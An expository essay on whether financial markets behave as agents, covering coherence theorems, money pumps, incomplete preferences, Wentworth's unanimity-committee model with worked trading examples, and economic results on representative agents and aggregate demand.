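# Are Markets Agents? Prices, Incomplete Preferences and Coherence Arguments

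## What it would mean for a market to be an agent

A market is a group of people who exchange goods or assets at prices. Economists call a financial market efficient when its prices already reflect the available information, so a trader who has only that information cannot count on beating the market. In the strict sense common in decision theory, an agent maximizes a utility function. The function gives every outcome a number, and the agent picks the outcome with the highest number within its reach. Coherence theorems connect these two ideas. According to them, roughly, a system either behaves as if it maximizes some utility function or wastes resources, which someone else may be able to pick up.

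Large financial markets are the standard example of something that nobody can easily exploit, so if the coherence theorems apply to them, they should have a utility function. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, started by asking "what's the utility function of the world's financial markets?" (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023, *Why Not Subagents?*). His first answer, in *Why Subagents?* (2019), was that in general there isn't one. He has since changed his mind, and economists have given other answers. The disagreement is partly about how markets work, and partly about what counts as a preference, what counts as exploitation, and what a market's preferences would be about.

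### A market with two traders

In an invented example, Ada and Ben trade grain and oil. Ada's utility from holding *g* sacks of grain and *o* jars of oil is *g*² × *o*, and Ben's is *g* × *o*², so both want some of each good, but Ada leans towards grain and Ben towards oil. Only the order of each person's utilities matters. Doubling all of Ada's would change none of her choices, and a utility of 256 for Ada can't be compared with a utility of 256 for Ben.

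Suppose each starts with six sacks and six jars, which gives each a utility of 216. At a price of one jar per sack, Ada wants to trade two jars for two sacks, and Ben wants the reverse. After the swap, Ada has eight sacks and four jars, Ben has four sacks and eight jars, and each has a utility of 256. This is an equilibrium because, at that price, supply equals demand and neither trader wants to trade further. The swap was also a Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody gained and nobody lost. Economists call a situation Pareto efficient when no Pareto improvement is possible.

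In the textbook theory of exchange, an efficient division of goods has a common set of prices that "supports" every trader's holding (*Introduction: Marginal Utility Matters*, the first chapter of a Cambridge University Press book on economic choice). At those prices, nothing a trader would like at least as well costs less than what the trader already has. For Ada and Ben, the supporting price is one for one. Ada's holding is worth twelve jars at that price, and any holding she would like better is worth more than twelve.

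An outsider now makes offers to the market as a whole and does not care which trader she deals with. If she offers two jars for one sack, Ada could take the deal and raise her utility to 294, or Ben could take it and raise his to 300. If she offers only one jar for one sack, the traders cannot share out the deal in a way that keeps them both at 256 or above, so she gets no sale. "The market accepts" means that the traders can find a way to carry out the offer that lowers nobody's utility and raises somebody's. *Why Subagents?* has nearly the same rule, and also lets the traders swap goods among themselves to make an outside offer acceptable to everyone.

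### Preferences, gaps and utility functions

The basic notion in the theory of preference is "at least as preferred as", and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses it to define the others. An agent strictly prefers X to Y when X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X. The agent is indifferent between X and Y when each is at least as preferred as the other, and has a preference gap between them when neither is.

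Preferences are complete if they contain no gaps. They are transitive if, whenever X is at least as preferred as Y and Y as Z, X is at least as preferred as Z. A utility function *u* represents them if X is at least as preferred as Y exactly when *u*(X) ≥ *u*(Y). Any two numbers can be ordered, and that order is transitive, so anything with a utility function has complete and transitive preferences. Conversely, complete and transitive preferences always have a utility function when there are finitely many options, but may not when there are infinitely many. The *Introduction* gives the usual exception, someone who always prefers the option with more of one good and considers a second good only to break ties.

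When outcomes are uncertain, the standard theory also requires the agent to rank gambles by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. This ranking depends on two further axioms, independence and continuity. The dispute over markets is mostly about completeness.

Gaps in an agent's preferences are easy to confuse with indifference, since in both cases the agent prefers neither option. The usual way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly and see whether the agent now prefers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with an example from Joseph Raz. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and finds neither better. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but to many people it doesn't seem to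 be. Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument, though a version for preferences was in print by 1958, when R. Duncan Luce credited it to Howard Raiffa.

The same example shows why a utility function cannot give the two sides of a gap the same number. If it did, the lawyer's career and the improved lawyer's career would both equal the clarinettist's, so the improvement would be worth nothing. Wentworth and Lorell make this point with pizza toppings and conclude that, in general, no utility function fits if B is preferred to A and a third option C has no preference relation to either.

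The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies to the claim that the careers case shows a real gap. Perhaps one career is better and the person doesn't know it, or perhaps "better" is vague and the case is borderline. These replies concern human judgment, and they matter less for a system known only by its trades, where the difference between indifference and a gap shows in behavior. An indifferent agent will swap back and forth between two options for free, and any small bonus settles its choice. In *Why Subagents?* an agent with a gap keeps whichever option it already has. Gustafsson also ties the distinction to small changes, because relabeling alone has no practical effect. If one took an agent with ordinary preferences and relabeled all its indifferences as gaps, with no other change, the agent would be no easier to exploit than before.

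### Sure losses and passed-up sure gains

The classic demonstration that some preferences are costly is the money pump. Gustafsson tells it as a story set in 1955, adapted from a paper of that year by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. A dean has three contracts on his desk:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

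The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank outweighs a slightly lower salary. But the candidate also prefers C to A, because C pays much more, so the preferences form a cycle. The candidate starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, then $20 to swap C for B, then $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. This is a sure loss, which means a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off by its own preferences whatever happens, even though the agent willingly accepts each trade.

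A candidate that foresaw the whole scheme might refuse the first swap. Gustafsson grants this, and he also holds that being exploited by someone who knows more than you is not necessarily a sign of irrationality. He therefore constructs versions of the pump in which the agent knows every offer in advance and still pays. The simple version is enough to show the kind of failing at issue.

A group can have cyclic preferences even when none of its members do. Gustafsson mentions the old example of majority voting. If a third of the voters rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A crowd that traded by majority vote could follow the dean through the whole cycle. Ada and Ben could not, because either of them can block a trade. Every trade they accept leaves each of them at least as well off as before, so no series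 of accepted trades can leave either worse off than at the start.

An agent can also do badly without any cycle. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets on a proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. The person is offered one bet right after the other, knows beforehand that both are coming, and cares only about money.

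Someone with a definite probability *p* of rain expects to make 15 − 25*p* dollars on Bet A and 25*p* − 10 on Bet B. Bet A has a positive expected result whenever *p* is below 60%, and Bet B whenever *p* is above 40%, so at least one of them always looks good. Elga's argument is aimed at someone whose opinion about rain is only a range, say from 10% to 80%. Their expected result then runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5 on Bet A, and from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10 on Bet B. Neither bet is clearly worth taking, so it seems permissible to refuse the first and then the second, which means missing out on the $5 from taking both.

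Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would refuse both bets, though he admits that he has no further argument against someone who sees nothing wrong with doing so. Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that his assumptions are too strong and that a person without exact probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of choices. The advance notice matters a good deal, because someone who learns of Bet B only after turning down Bet A was never offered a certain $5.

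Ada and Ben can fail in the same way. Suppose the outsider now specifies who gives and who receives in each offer, and the traders decide on each offer separately and cannot compensate each other afterwards. The first offer takes one sack from Ada and gives two to Ben, and Ada blocks it. The second takes one sack from Ben and gives two to Ada, and Ben blocks it. If they had accepted both, each would have gained a sack, raising Ada's utility from 256 to 324 and Ben's from 256 to 320.

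Ordinarily, only the candidate with the three contracts counts as exploited. The dean has $60 that used to belong to the candidate, who paid, in Gustafsson's phrase, for "something they could have kept for free". The person who refuses Elga's bets has as much money as before, and so does the bookmaker, who would have lost $5 if the person had accepted. People in a competitive market also look for money pumps because they can profit from them, whereas an outsider earns nothing when Ada and Ben turn her down. "Inexploitable" therefore means only that a system is not open to sure losses, and an inexploitable system can still pass up sure gains.

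### Holdings, allocations and beliefs

"The market's preferences" could refer to several things. The most obvious is a ranking of aggregate holdings, the total of each good regardless of who owns it. When the outsider buys one sack for two jars, the market's totals go from twelve sacks and twelve jars to eleven sacks and fourteen jars, and one could say that the market prefers the second pair of totals to the first. If a single utility function over such totals accounted for everything the market does, economists would say the market has a representative agent, an imaginary consumer whose choices match those of the whole market.

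A finer description tracks allocations, meaning exactly who owns what. The outsider's purchase changes the totals in the same way whether Ada or Ben sells, but the resulting allocations differ. A reply in the discussion below *Why Subagents?* makes the same point about real markets. If someone offers the market $5,000 for five Apple shares, the shares could come from any combination of the people who hold them, and the money could go to any combination too. Ada and Ben would each rather be the one who sold. Once one of them has sold, that person won't agree to switch places with the other, and a drop of extra oil would not change that. By the small-improvement test, this is a preference gap, provided that trades nobody blocks are the right evidence of what a market prefers.

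The remaining candidate is a belief rather than a preference. Suppose traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and its price settles at 60 cents. The price can naturally be read as the market's belief that rain is 60% likely, given some assumptions about the traders' wealth and attitude to risk. Beliefs of this sort can also lead to sure losses. If the market would pay 60 cents for the rain contract and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it stays dry, an outsider can sell it both for $1.10, pay out $1 whatever the weather, and keep ten cents. Prices can rule out such losses without showing what, if anything, the market is trying to bring about.

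In 2019, Wentworth held that a market is an agent with incomplete preferences and acts like a unanimity committee, a group of utility maximizers that accepts a change only if it leaves no member worse off. Wentworth and Lorell think such a market tends to become a utility maximizer, since its traders stand to gain from contracts that would complete its preferences. The economic theory of aggregation treats a market as a collection of individuals. Even if each of them chooses consistently, their total demand at each price need not match what any single consumer would buy. For the economist Friedrich Hayek, a market uses knowledge that no one person possesses, and it has no aims of its own. The last view treats a market as a reasoner whose beliefs are its prices. Traders who bet badly lose money, and with it their influence on those beliefs.

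## The view that markets have incomplete preferences

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) starts from the money pump argument, which is a good reason to avoid cyclic preferences. But an agent can have gaps in its preferences without having any cycles. Wentworth works out how such an agent behaves, first for someone choosing a pizza and then for a market.

### The pizza committee

His running example is an agent that chooses pizza toppings. It likes any topping better than plain cheese, and it likes pepperoni and mushroom together better than either alone. Between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, it keeps whichever it already has.

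Wentworth draws these preferences as a graph, with arrows from each pizza to the pizzas the agent would swap it for. Arrows lead from plain cheese to pepperoni and to mushroom, and from each of those to the pizza with both. The agent prefers pizza A to pizza B exactly when a path of arrows leads from B to A. No path connects pepperoni and mushroom in either direction. The graph is also acyclic, meaning that no path leads back to its starting point, and this is all Wentworth means when he calls preferences "consistent".

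We can still score these pizzas by putting them in a line where every arrow points forward, such as plain, pepperoni, mushroom, both, and using each pizza's position as its score. Wentworth calls the result a "weak utility function". If the agent prefers one pizza to another, the preferred pizza has the higher score, but a higher score doesn't always mean the agent has a preference. Mushroom scores higher than pepperoni here only because one had to come before the other, and the order plain, mushroom, pepperoni, both would work just as well.

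Wentworth's complaint about weak utility functions is that they treat the missing preference as a fact nobody has found out yet. If the agent secretly preferred mushroom, it would sooner or later give up a pepperoni pizza to get one, and this agent never does. It has "a real preference to stay in the current state". He therefore replaces the agent with a committee of two. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, the other only about getting mushrooms, and both must agree to any change. The four pizzas then fit on a two-dimensional grid:

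| | No pepperoni | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Mushroom only | Both |
| No mushroom | Plain cheese | Pepperoni only |

The pepperoni member's utility rises from left to right, and the mushroom member's rises from bottom to top. The committee accepts a swap if it moves right or up without moving left or down. A swap from pepperoni to mushroom moves up but left, so the pepperoni member blocks it, and the mushroom member blocks the reverse swap. An outsider who sees only the swaps can't tell the committee from the original agent.

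The rule "keep what you have" covers swaps, so it doesn't determine what an agent with nothing should choose. A reader of the essay asked what the agent would do if it had no pizza and someone offered it pepperoni or mushroom. Wentworth replied that the agent's preferences don't settle the choice, which depends on its internal workings. The committee could likewise choose either pizza, because both members prefer either one to having none and so neither has grounds for a veto.

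### From any acyclic graph to a committee

The same construction works for every acyclic graph with finitely many options. The committee has one member for each way of lining up the options so that all the arrows point forward, and each member ranks later options higher. If the agent prefers B to A, B comes after A in every line, so the members unanimously approve swapping A for B. If the agent has a gap between A and B, some members rank A higher and others rank B higher, so at least one member vetoes a swap in either direction.

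If the agent has no preference between A and B, some lines put A before B and others put B before A. To see why, suppose we add an arrow from A to B. That could create a cycle only if a path already led from B to A, and no such path exists because the pair is a gap. The graph is therefore still acyclic, and we can line up its options with A before B. Adding an arrow from B to A instead gives a line with B before A.

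Mathematicians knew this result long before anyone applied it to committees. They call a ranking that may contain gaps a partial order, and each complete ranking that agrees with it a linear extension. *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019) states the Dushnik-Miller theorem that every partial order is the intersection of its linear extensions, and applies it to preferences over a finite set of alternatives. This means that a partial order ranks one option above another exactly when all its linear extensions do. To allow for indifference, we give options that the agent would freely exchange for each other the same place in every complete ranking.

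Defining preference as a path of arrows also assumes transitivity, so the theorem drops only completeness. An agent might swap plain cheese for pepperoni, and pepperoni for both toppings, but refuse to swap plain cheese directly for both. Its graph has no cycle, yet no unanimity committee would act this way, because members who lose nothing at either step lose nothing from the two together. Wentworth's definition still counts this agent as preferring both toppings to plain cheese.

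### How many members a committee needs

A committee with one member for every possible line usually has far more members than it needs. The order dimension of a partial order, which Dushnik and Miller introduced in *Partially Ordered Sets* (1941), is the smallest number of rankings whose intersection gives that order. Equivalently, it is the smallest number of coordinates we can assign to each option so that B is preferred to A exactly when B is higher on every coordinate.

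For the pizzas, two rankings are enough:

| Pizza | Place in the first ranking | Place in the second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 1 | 1 |
| Mushroom only | 2 | 3 |
| Pepperoni only | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

Pepperoni is above mushroom in one ranking and below it in the other, and every other pair has the same order in both. A single ranking would not be enough because it leaves no pair unranked, so the order dimension is two. A dimension of one means the preferences are complete, so with finitely many options the "committee" is a single utility maximizer.

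The members in this table differ slightly from those in the grid. The pepperoni fan in the grid didn't care about mushrooms, whereas the member with the first ranking prefers having both toppings to having pepperoni alone. Both committees accept and refuse the same swaps, so we can't tell from the agent's behavior which committee, if either, it actually contains.

*The Dimension of Divisibility Orders and Multiset Posets* (2022) notes that a finite set of options never needs more members than it has options. Hiraguchi proved that with four or more options, the dimension is at most half the number of options, as *Standard Examples as Subposets of Posets* (2013) reports. He also showed that the dimension is at most the size of the largest set of options in which no two are ranked, according to the entry *Dimension of a partially ordered set* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Both of Hiraguchi's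 limits are two for the pizza agent.

Some preferences need a committee with half as many members as there are options. Suppose a menu has ten toppings and offers twenty pizzas, ten with a single topping and ten with all but one. The agent prefers one pizza to another only when it has all the other's toppings and more. It therefore has a gap between "olives only" and "all but olives", so at least one member must rank "olives only" higher. That member cannot also rank "ham only" above "all but ham", because the ranking would then contain a cycle, with "olives only" above "all but olives", which is above "ham only", which is above "all but ham", which is above "olives only". Each topping therefore needs a different member, so the committee needs ten members for the twenty pizzas.

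Wentworth warns that with infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members. It can then matter whether members have rankings or numerical utilities. Someone who considers a second good only to break ties has complete preferences, and so an order dimension of one. But *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) reports that representing these preferences takes uncountably many real-valued utilities. If pepper and oil are divisible, a person could also own infinitely many different amounts of them, so the finite theorem doesn't strictly cover a market in such goods. A market's traders already form a committee, though, so the theorem isn't needed to show that one exists. The theorem adds that markets are not an exception, since anything with finitely many options and acyclic preferences behaves like a group whose members each have a veto.

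### Wealth as a hidden state

So far the agent's preferences have depended only on what it has now. In Wentworth's next example, a traveler prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia, so no fixed ranking of the two cities describes the traveler's preferences. Wentworth splits New York into two states, "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia", and keeps splitting states until the traveler's choices depend only on the current state.

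The two New Yorks look identical from outside, and no single move leads from one to the other. The traveler therefore never chooses between them, and Wentworth treats this as a gap in the traveler's preferences. Path-dependent preferences over cities thus become incomplete preferences over more detailed states, and if these are acyclic, the committee theorem applies. The method is so flexible that it may make committees too easy to find.

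The hidden part of a market's state is the distribution of wealth. Two markets with the same goods and prices may respond differently to the same offer if different people own the goods. Traders won't just give their wealth away to one another, so the market stays in whatever distribution it has reached. In general, then, a market has no representative agent, though economists have worked out when one exists.

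A reader objected that the line between internal and external is arbitrary, since it seems to depend on what we can observe. Wentworth answered that it does not depend on observation. Much of the distribution of wealth is visible, but he calls it internal because the market cannot choose it, even in principle, and he thinks a market that could choose it would no longer work as a market. This reply holds for offers to the market as a whole, but it is less convincing for offers that specify who gives and who receives, like those the outsider made to Ada and Ben, because such offers make different distributions of wealth available.

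### One offer, two answers

In a constructed example of hidden wealth, Alice, Bob and Carol trade peppers and mushrooms. With *p* peppers and *m* mushrooms, Alice gets a utility of *p*² × *m*, Bob gets *p* × *m*² and Carol gets *p* × *m*. Before any trade with outsiders, the market always has 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms in total. An outsider offers it 105 peppers for 50 mushrooms, which would leave it with 205 peppers and 50 mushrooms.

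Suppose first that Carol owns everything. She is content to hold equal amounts at a price of one pepper per mushroom, so that is the market price. The deal would raise her utility from 100 × 100 = 10,000 to 205 × 50 = 10,250. Alice and Bob have nothing to lose, so the market accepts.

Suppose that Carol owns nothing, Alice has 66.7 peppers and 33.3 mushrooms, and Bob has 33.3 peppers and 66.7 mushrooms. The price is again one for one, because at that price Alice wants twice as many peppers as mushrooms and Bob wants the reverse. Each has a utility of about 148,000. If they took the deal and kept Bob's utility the same, Alice could get at best about 108 peppers and 11 mushrooms. Her utility would fall to about 127,000, so she would refuse. With only 50 mushrooms left, the two of them would need at least 213.4 peppers for neither to lose, but after the deal they would have only 205.

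| Owners of the goods | Extra peppers needed to give up 50 mushrooms |
|---|---|
| Carol owns everything | 100 |
| Carol owns half of each good; Alice and Bob share the rest in the proportions above | about 106 |
| Alice and Bob own everything | about 113.4 |

The totals and the price are the same in all three cases. No utility function over totals can account for both Carol's answer and Alice and Bob's, because it would have to rank 205 peppers and 50 mushrooms above 100 of each to fit Carol's answer, but not to fit Alice and Bob's.

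The example needs Carol because, with only Alice and Bob in the market, the totals and the price would determine exactly how much each of them owned. It also needs a large offer, like this one for half of all the mushrooms. When the amounts are small enough, the market turns down anything worse than one pepper per mushroom and accepts anything better, no matter who owns the goods.

Comparing two markets with different owners shows only that wealth matters. Showing path dependence requires two routes from the same starting point. Suppose all three traders have nothing, and a free shipment of 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms arrives. The unanimity rule allows Carol to take it all, because that makes her better off and nobody worse off. It also allows Alice and Bob to divide the shipment between them. The traders can't then move from either outcome to the other by unanimous decision, and the market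 will accept the outsider's later offer in one case and refuse it in the other.

This works because the unanimity rule doesn't settle who gets the benefit of a trade. Wentworth acknowledges in the discussion of his essay that a market's behavior is underspecified, and says that economists call the set of possible results the contract curve. Markets have further rules that narrow this set. The most important is that everyone trades at the same price. In real markets this is only approximately true, and the exact result depends on details such as who acts as market maker.

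### The argument with Soares

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute debated these points with Wentworth and wrote up the exchange in his own words as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth told Soares that the dialogue didn't misrepresent his views in any important way.

The dialogue's own pepper example contains a mistake. Alice's utility there is log₁₀ *p* + log₁₀₀ *m*, Bob's is log₁₀₀ *p* + log₁₀ *m*, and a mushroom costs three peppers. Soares miscalculates the marginal utilities and has Alice holding 1.5 peppers per mushroom and Bob holding 6, when Alice should hold 6 and Bob 1.5. He then offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms and finds that Alice would accept and Bob would refuse. With the correct holdings, both refuse, because the offer is 2.5 peppers per mushroom and the market price is 3. The totals also differ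 between his two cases, with about 30,000 peppers in one and 120,000 in the other, so even a market with a utility function over totals might have answered differently in each. The example with Carol avoids both problems, and Wentworth's general point still holds.

Soares and Wentworth agree that to have a utility function, a system must not pass up sure gains, as well as being impossible to pump for money. In the dialogue, Wentworth gives the example that anyone who refuses to trade a mushroom for a pepper should be willing to trade a pepper for two mushrooms, since making both trades yields a free mushroom. A commenter pointed out that this needs further assumptions, because a person who has no mushrooms and no use for them can sensibly refuse both trades.

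Wentworth and Soares disagree about which of these properties to expect in the world. In the dialogue, Wentworth argues that competition selects against systems that can be pumped, because they soon lose the valuable resources they control. The systems we find are therefore mostly ones that can't be pumped. He sees no comparable pressure against path dependence. In *Why Subagents?* he applies the same reasoning to people, whose choices also seem to depend heavily on their past, and suggests that committees often describe them better than single utility functions do. Soares replies that path dependence makes a system pass up sure gains, and he expects a market of competent traders to avoid this. Wentworth has since moved towards this position in *Why Not Subagents?*.

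Soares also questions the description of the market. He says nobody claimed that traders with preferences over goods must combine into an agent with preferences over the same goods. The natural candidate is an agent with preferences over allocations, which can depend on whether Alice or Bob receives the peppers. On his view, the hidden state appears only because we looked at total goods instead of who owns them.

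Wentworth accepts the finer description but argues that it still doesn't produce a utility function. His example is a pair of offers like the ones that Ada and Ben blocked. Each trader refuses the offer that would make them worse off, although accepting both offers would leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. This seems right under the unanimity rule. Describing the market by its allocations removes the path dependence, but the market's preferences are still incomplete, again because each trader can refuse to become poorer.

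### Whether the committee or its voting rule does the work

Another reader of *Why Subagents?* tried further examples and concluded that the incomplete preferences came entirely from the unanimity rule, not from having subagents. A mind might well consist of many parts that don't need each other's permission, and then its preferences need not look like Wentworth's graphs. For example, if the parts decide by majority vote, the resulting preferences can be cyclic.

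Wentworth largely agreed, writing that the result depends mostly on the structure in which the members interact. But he added that some structures, including markets, behave like unanimity committees without looking like them. Each trader can veto changes to their own basket of goods, even though thousands of shareholders don't meet to approve each sale. In this model, traders don't care what happens to anyone else's basket, so they would have no reason to use a wider veto if they had one.

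This is a good answer for the theory of exchange, but it fits real traders less well, because most of them own things they intend to sell. If an outsider sells Carol a large quantity of cheap mushrooms, the price of mushrooms falls, and Bob's stock is worth less although he has the same basket. He would vote against the sale, but he has no say in it. A market therefore acts like a unanimity committee as long as its traders care about the goods they hold and not about what those goods would sell for.

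### What the argument leaves out

The choices discussed so far have certain outcomes, but traders in financial markets mostly buy and sell things with uncertain payoffs. Wentworth conjectured that an inexploitable system facing uncertainty would behave like a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers, each with its own probabilities and utilities. He called this "a wide-open problem". In a later comment, he said that the case without uncertainty is dramatically easier than the one that really matters, and that he would ideally like a coherence theorem.

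The committee theorem falls short of a full coherence theorem because it starts with a given set of acyclic preferences. A full coherence theorem would start with a system that receives uncertain offers, define what it means to exploit that system, and prove that only committees avoid exploitation. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok supplied part of this. They showed that an agent who satisfies the usual axioms for choosing between gambles, apart from completeness, acts as if it had a set of utility functions and preferred one gamble to another only when all of them agreed. But their result takes the probabilities as given and assumes the other axioms instead of deriving them from the threat of exploitation.

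Members who disagree about probabilities can block each other even if they all want the same thing. For example, a committee might have two members who care only about money, one of whom thinks the probability of rain is 10% and the other 80%. If they are offered Elga's two bets separately, the member who expects rain vetoes Bet A and the other vetoes Bet B, although both would have accepted the bets as a package for a sure $5.

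## When a market's demand can be described by one utility function

Economists usually study what people buy at given prices, not which swaps they would accept. A person's demand is the bundle of goods they choose at each set of prices and each income, and market demand is the sum of everyone's bundles. Even if everyone in a market maximizes a utility function, market demand generally doesn't look like the choices of a single utility maximizer. It does under certain conditions, most of which concern how wealth is divided among the traders.

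### When the division of wealth makes no difference

The strictest condition is that market demand depends only on prices and total income, so moving money from one person to another does not change it. When we take a dollar from Bob and give it to Alice, total purchases stay the same only if Alice buys exactly what Bob gives up. At given prices, then, everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way, whether they are rich or poor. If we graph each person's purchases of a good against their income, the graphs, called Engel curves, must be parallel straight lines.

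Giovanni Antonelli found this condition in 1886, and W. M. Gorman worked it out again in 1953. When it holds, total demand is always compatible with maximizing a utility function. But Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, remark that this sounds like an impossibility result, because household spending data are strong evidence against the condition.

Gorman later showed that the condition essentially requires either that everyone spends all additional income on the same one good, or that everyone has identical homothetic preferences (Jackson and Yariv, *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, 2018). Preferences are homothetic if a person whose income doubles buys twice as much of everything. Alice and Bob from the pepper market both have homothetic preferences. Alice, whose utility is *p*² × *m*, always spends two-thirds of her money on peppers,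 and Bob, whose utility is *p* × *m*², always spends one-third. But their preferences aren't identical, so each dollar that moves from Bob to Alice raises the market's spending on peppers by 33 cents.

### When everyone's share of wealth is fixed

In 1961, Edmund Eisenberg proved that if everyone has homothetic preferences, which may differ from person to person, and each person's share of total income is fixed, then market demand is that of a single consumer with a utility function. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024) call this the aggregate consumer in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*. Unlike the preferences of Gorman's representative, the aggregate consumer's preferences depend on how income is divided.

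The case of Alice and Bob needs only some accounting. Suppose total income is *B*, and Alice has a share *a* of it. She spends two-thirds of *aB* on peppers, and Bob spends one-third of (1 − *a*)*B*. Dividing the sum by *B* gives the share of its income that the whole market spends on peppers:

(2/3) × *a* + (1/3) × (1 − *a*) = (1 + *a*)/3.

This is the average of the two traders' spending shares, weighted by their wealth. The same calculation works for any number of traders and goods. If *a* never changes, the traders together always spend the same fraction of their income on peppers, as a single consumer with suitable preferences would. For example, if Alice and Bob have equal wealth, together they spend half their money on each good, as Carol does.

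In the general case, we first scale each person's utility so that doubling their goods doubles their utility. Apart from a constant factor, the aggregate consumer's utility for a given total of goods is then the largest value of *A*ᵃ × *B*¹⁻ᵃ that any division of those goods can produce, where *A* and *B* are now Alice's and Bob's utilities. Finding that division can be hard, so Sandomirskiy and Ushchev simplify the problem by using each person's expenditure function, which gives the lowest cost of reaching a utility of one at each set of prices. The logarithm of the aggregate consumer's expenditure function is the average of the logarithms of the traders' expenditure functions, weighted by income.

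An aggregate consumer need not resemble anyone in the market. In one of Sandomirskiy and Ushchev's examples, each person wants only one good, different from everyone else's, and spends their whole budget on it, while the aggregate consumer wants some of every good.

The traders may also refuse a trade that the aggregate consumer would accept. Suppose Alice and Bob own 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms between them and are equally wealthy. Their aggregate consumer ranks totals as Carol does, so it would accept 105 peppers for 50 mushrooms. But Alice and Bob refused that offer. If they took it and remained equally wealthy at the new market price, Alice's utility would rise from about 148,000 to about 311,000, while Bob's would fall from about 148,000 to about 76,000. The aggregate consumer's utility function weighs Alice's gain against Bob's loss, but Bob vetoes the deal. One utility function can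 therefore describe a market's demand even when the market, as a committee, has preference gaps.

Michael Jerison proved a converse to Eisenberg's theorem in 1984. As Sandomirskiy and Ushchev report, if consumers' preferences differ and aren't homothetic, total demand may not match any single consumer's choices as incomes vary, even if each consumer's share of total income stays the same.

### Weights that come from the equilibrium

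Another way to find a utility function is to start from an equilibrium and work backwards. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that, under standard assumptions, a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of the traders' utilities. This is because an equilibrium is Pareto efficient, and when utility functions are concave (roughly, when extra goods add less and less utility), every Pareto efficient allocation maximizes such a sum for some set of weights.

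We can take logarithms of Alice's and Bob's utilities and scale them, so that Alice's is (2/3) ln *p* + (1/3) ln *m* and Bob's is (1/3) ln *p* + (2/3) ln *m*. The weights are then their shares of wealth. If Alice has 10% of the wealth, the equilibrium maximizes a sum with 10% of the weight on her utility and 90% on Bob's. If her share grows, so does her weight, and the market maximizes a different weighted sum. We can't work out the weights until we know the equilibrium.

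Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, describes a related "trick" in macroeconomics, which is to invent a consumer who would choose the market's total at the equilibrium prices. This always works for efficient equilibria, but the consumer's choice only has to match the market's total at that equilibrium. After a change in policy, the two may well differ.

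In 1982, George Constantinides extended the weighted-sum approach to asset prices in complete markets, where people can buy insurance against every possible event. They then share their risks efficiently, so weights exist as before. An Oxford economics lecture, *Lecture 0*, notes that distribution can still matter when there is such a representative agent, since the weights and the division of wealth can affect the total. When people can't insure against everything, the representative agent's utility function can be very odd. *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* (An, Chang and Kim, 2008) models an economy with incomplete capital markets and indivisible labor. To account for that economy's total employment and consumption, a single household would need a utility function that was unstable or not concave.

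The weights would stay the same if somebody kept redistributing wealth for that purpose. Paul Samuelson showed in 1956 that a household that redistributes its income to maximize a common measure of welfare behaves like one consumer. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) similarly shows that, for finitely many observations, a representative consumer exists quite generally if the division of income can adjust. But Wentworth thinks a market can't redistribute wealth in this way.

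### How a market can contradict itself

The weak axiom of revealed preference is a simple test of whether choices could come from one utility function. If somebody chooses bundle X when they could have afforded a different bundle Y, they should never choose Y when they could have afforded X. A textbook consumer always passes. In the constructed example below, Alice and Bob each pass the test, but their combined choices fail it.

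| | First occasion | Second occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a pepper | 4 | 5 |
| Price of a mushroom | 5 | 4 |
| Total spending | 180 | 180 |
| Alice's share of wealth | 10% | 90% |
| Share of spending on peppers | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Peppers bought | 16.5 | 22.8 |
| Mushrooms bought | 22.8 | 16.5 |
| Cost of the bundle at the other occasion's prices | 173.7 | 173.7 |

On each occasion, Alice and Bob could have afforded the other occasion's bundle and had 6.3 left over. If we treat the market as a single consumer, it therefore chose each bundle over the other, which no utility function over totals can explain.

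The contradiction arises because Alice's share of the wealth changed. If it had stayed the same, Eisenberg's theorem would rule out a violation. With these prices, the market violates the weak axiom when Alice has less than a third of the wealth on the first occasion and more than two-thirds on the second. If nobody had debts, the price change alone couldn't shift wealth that far. For example, 20 peppers and 20 mushrooms are worth 180 on both occasions, and if Alice owned all the peppers and Bob all the mushrooms, her share would rise only from 44% to 56%. She must have become richer in some other way, perhaps by winning a bet against Bob.

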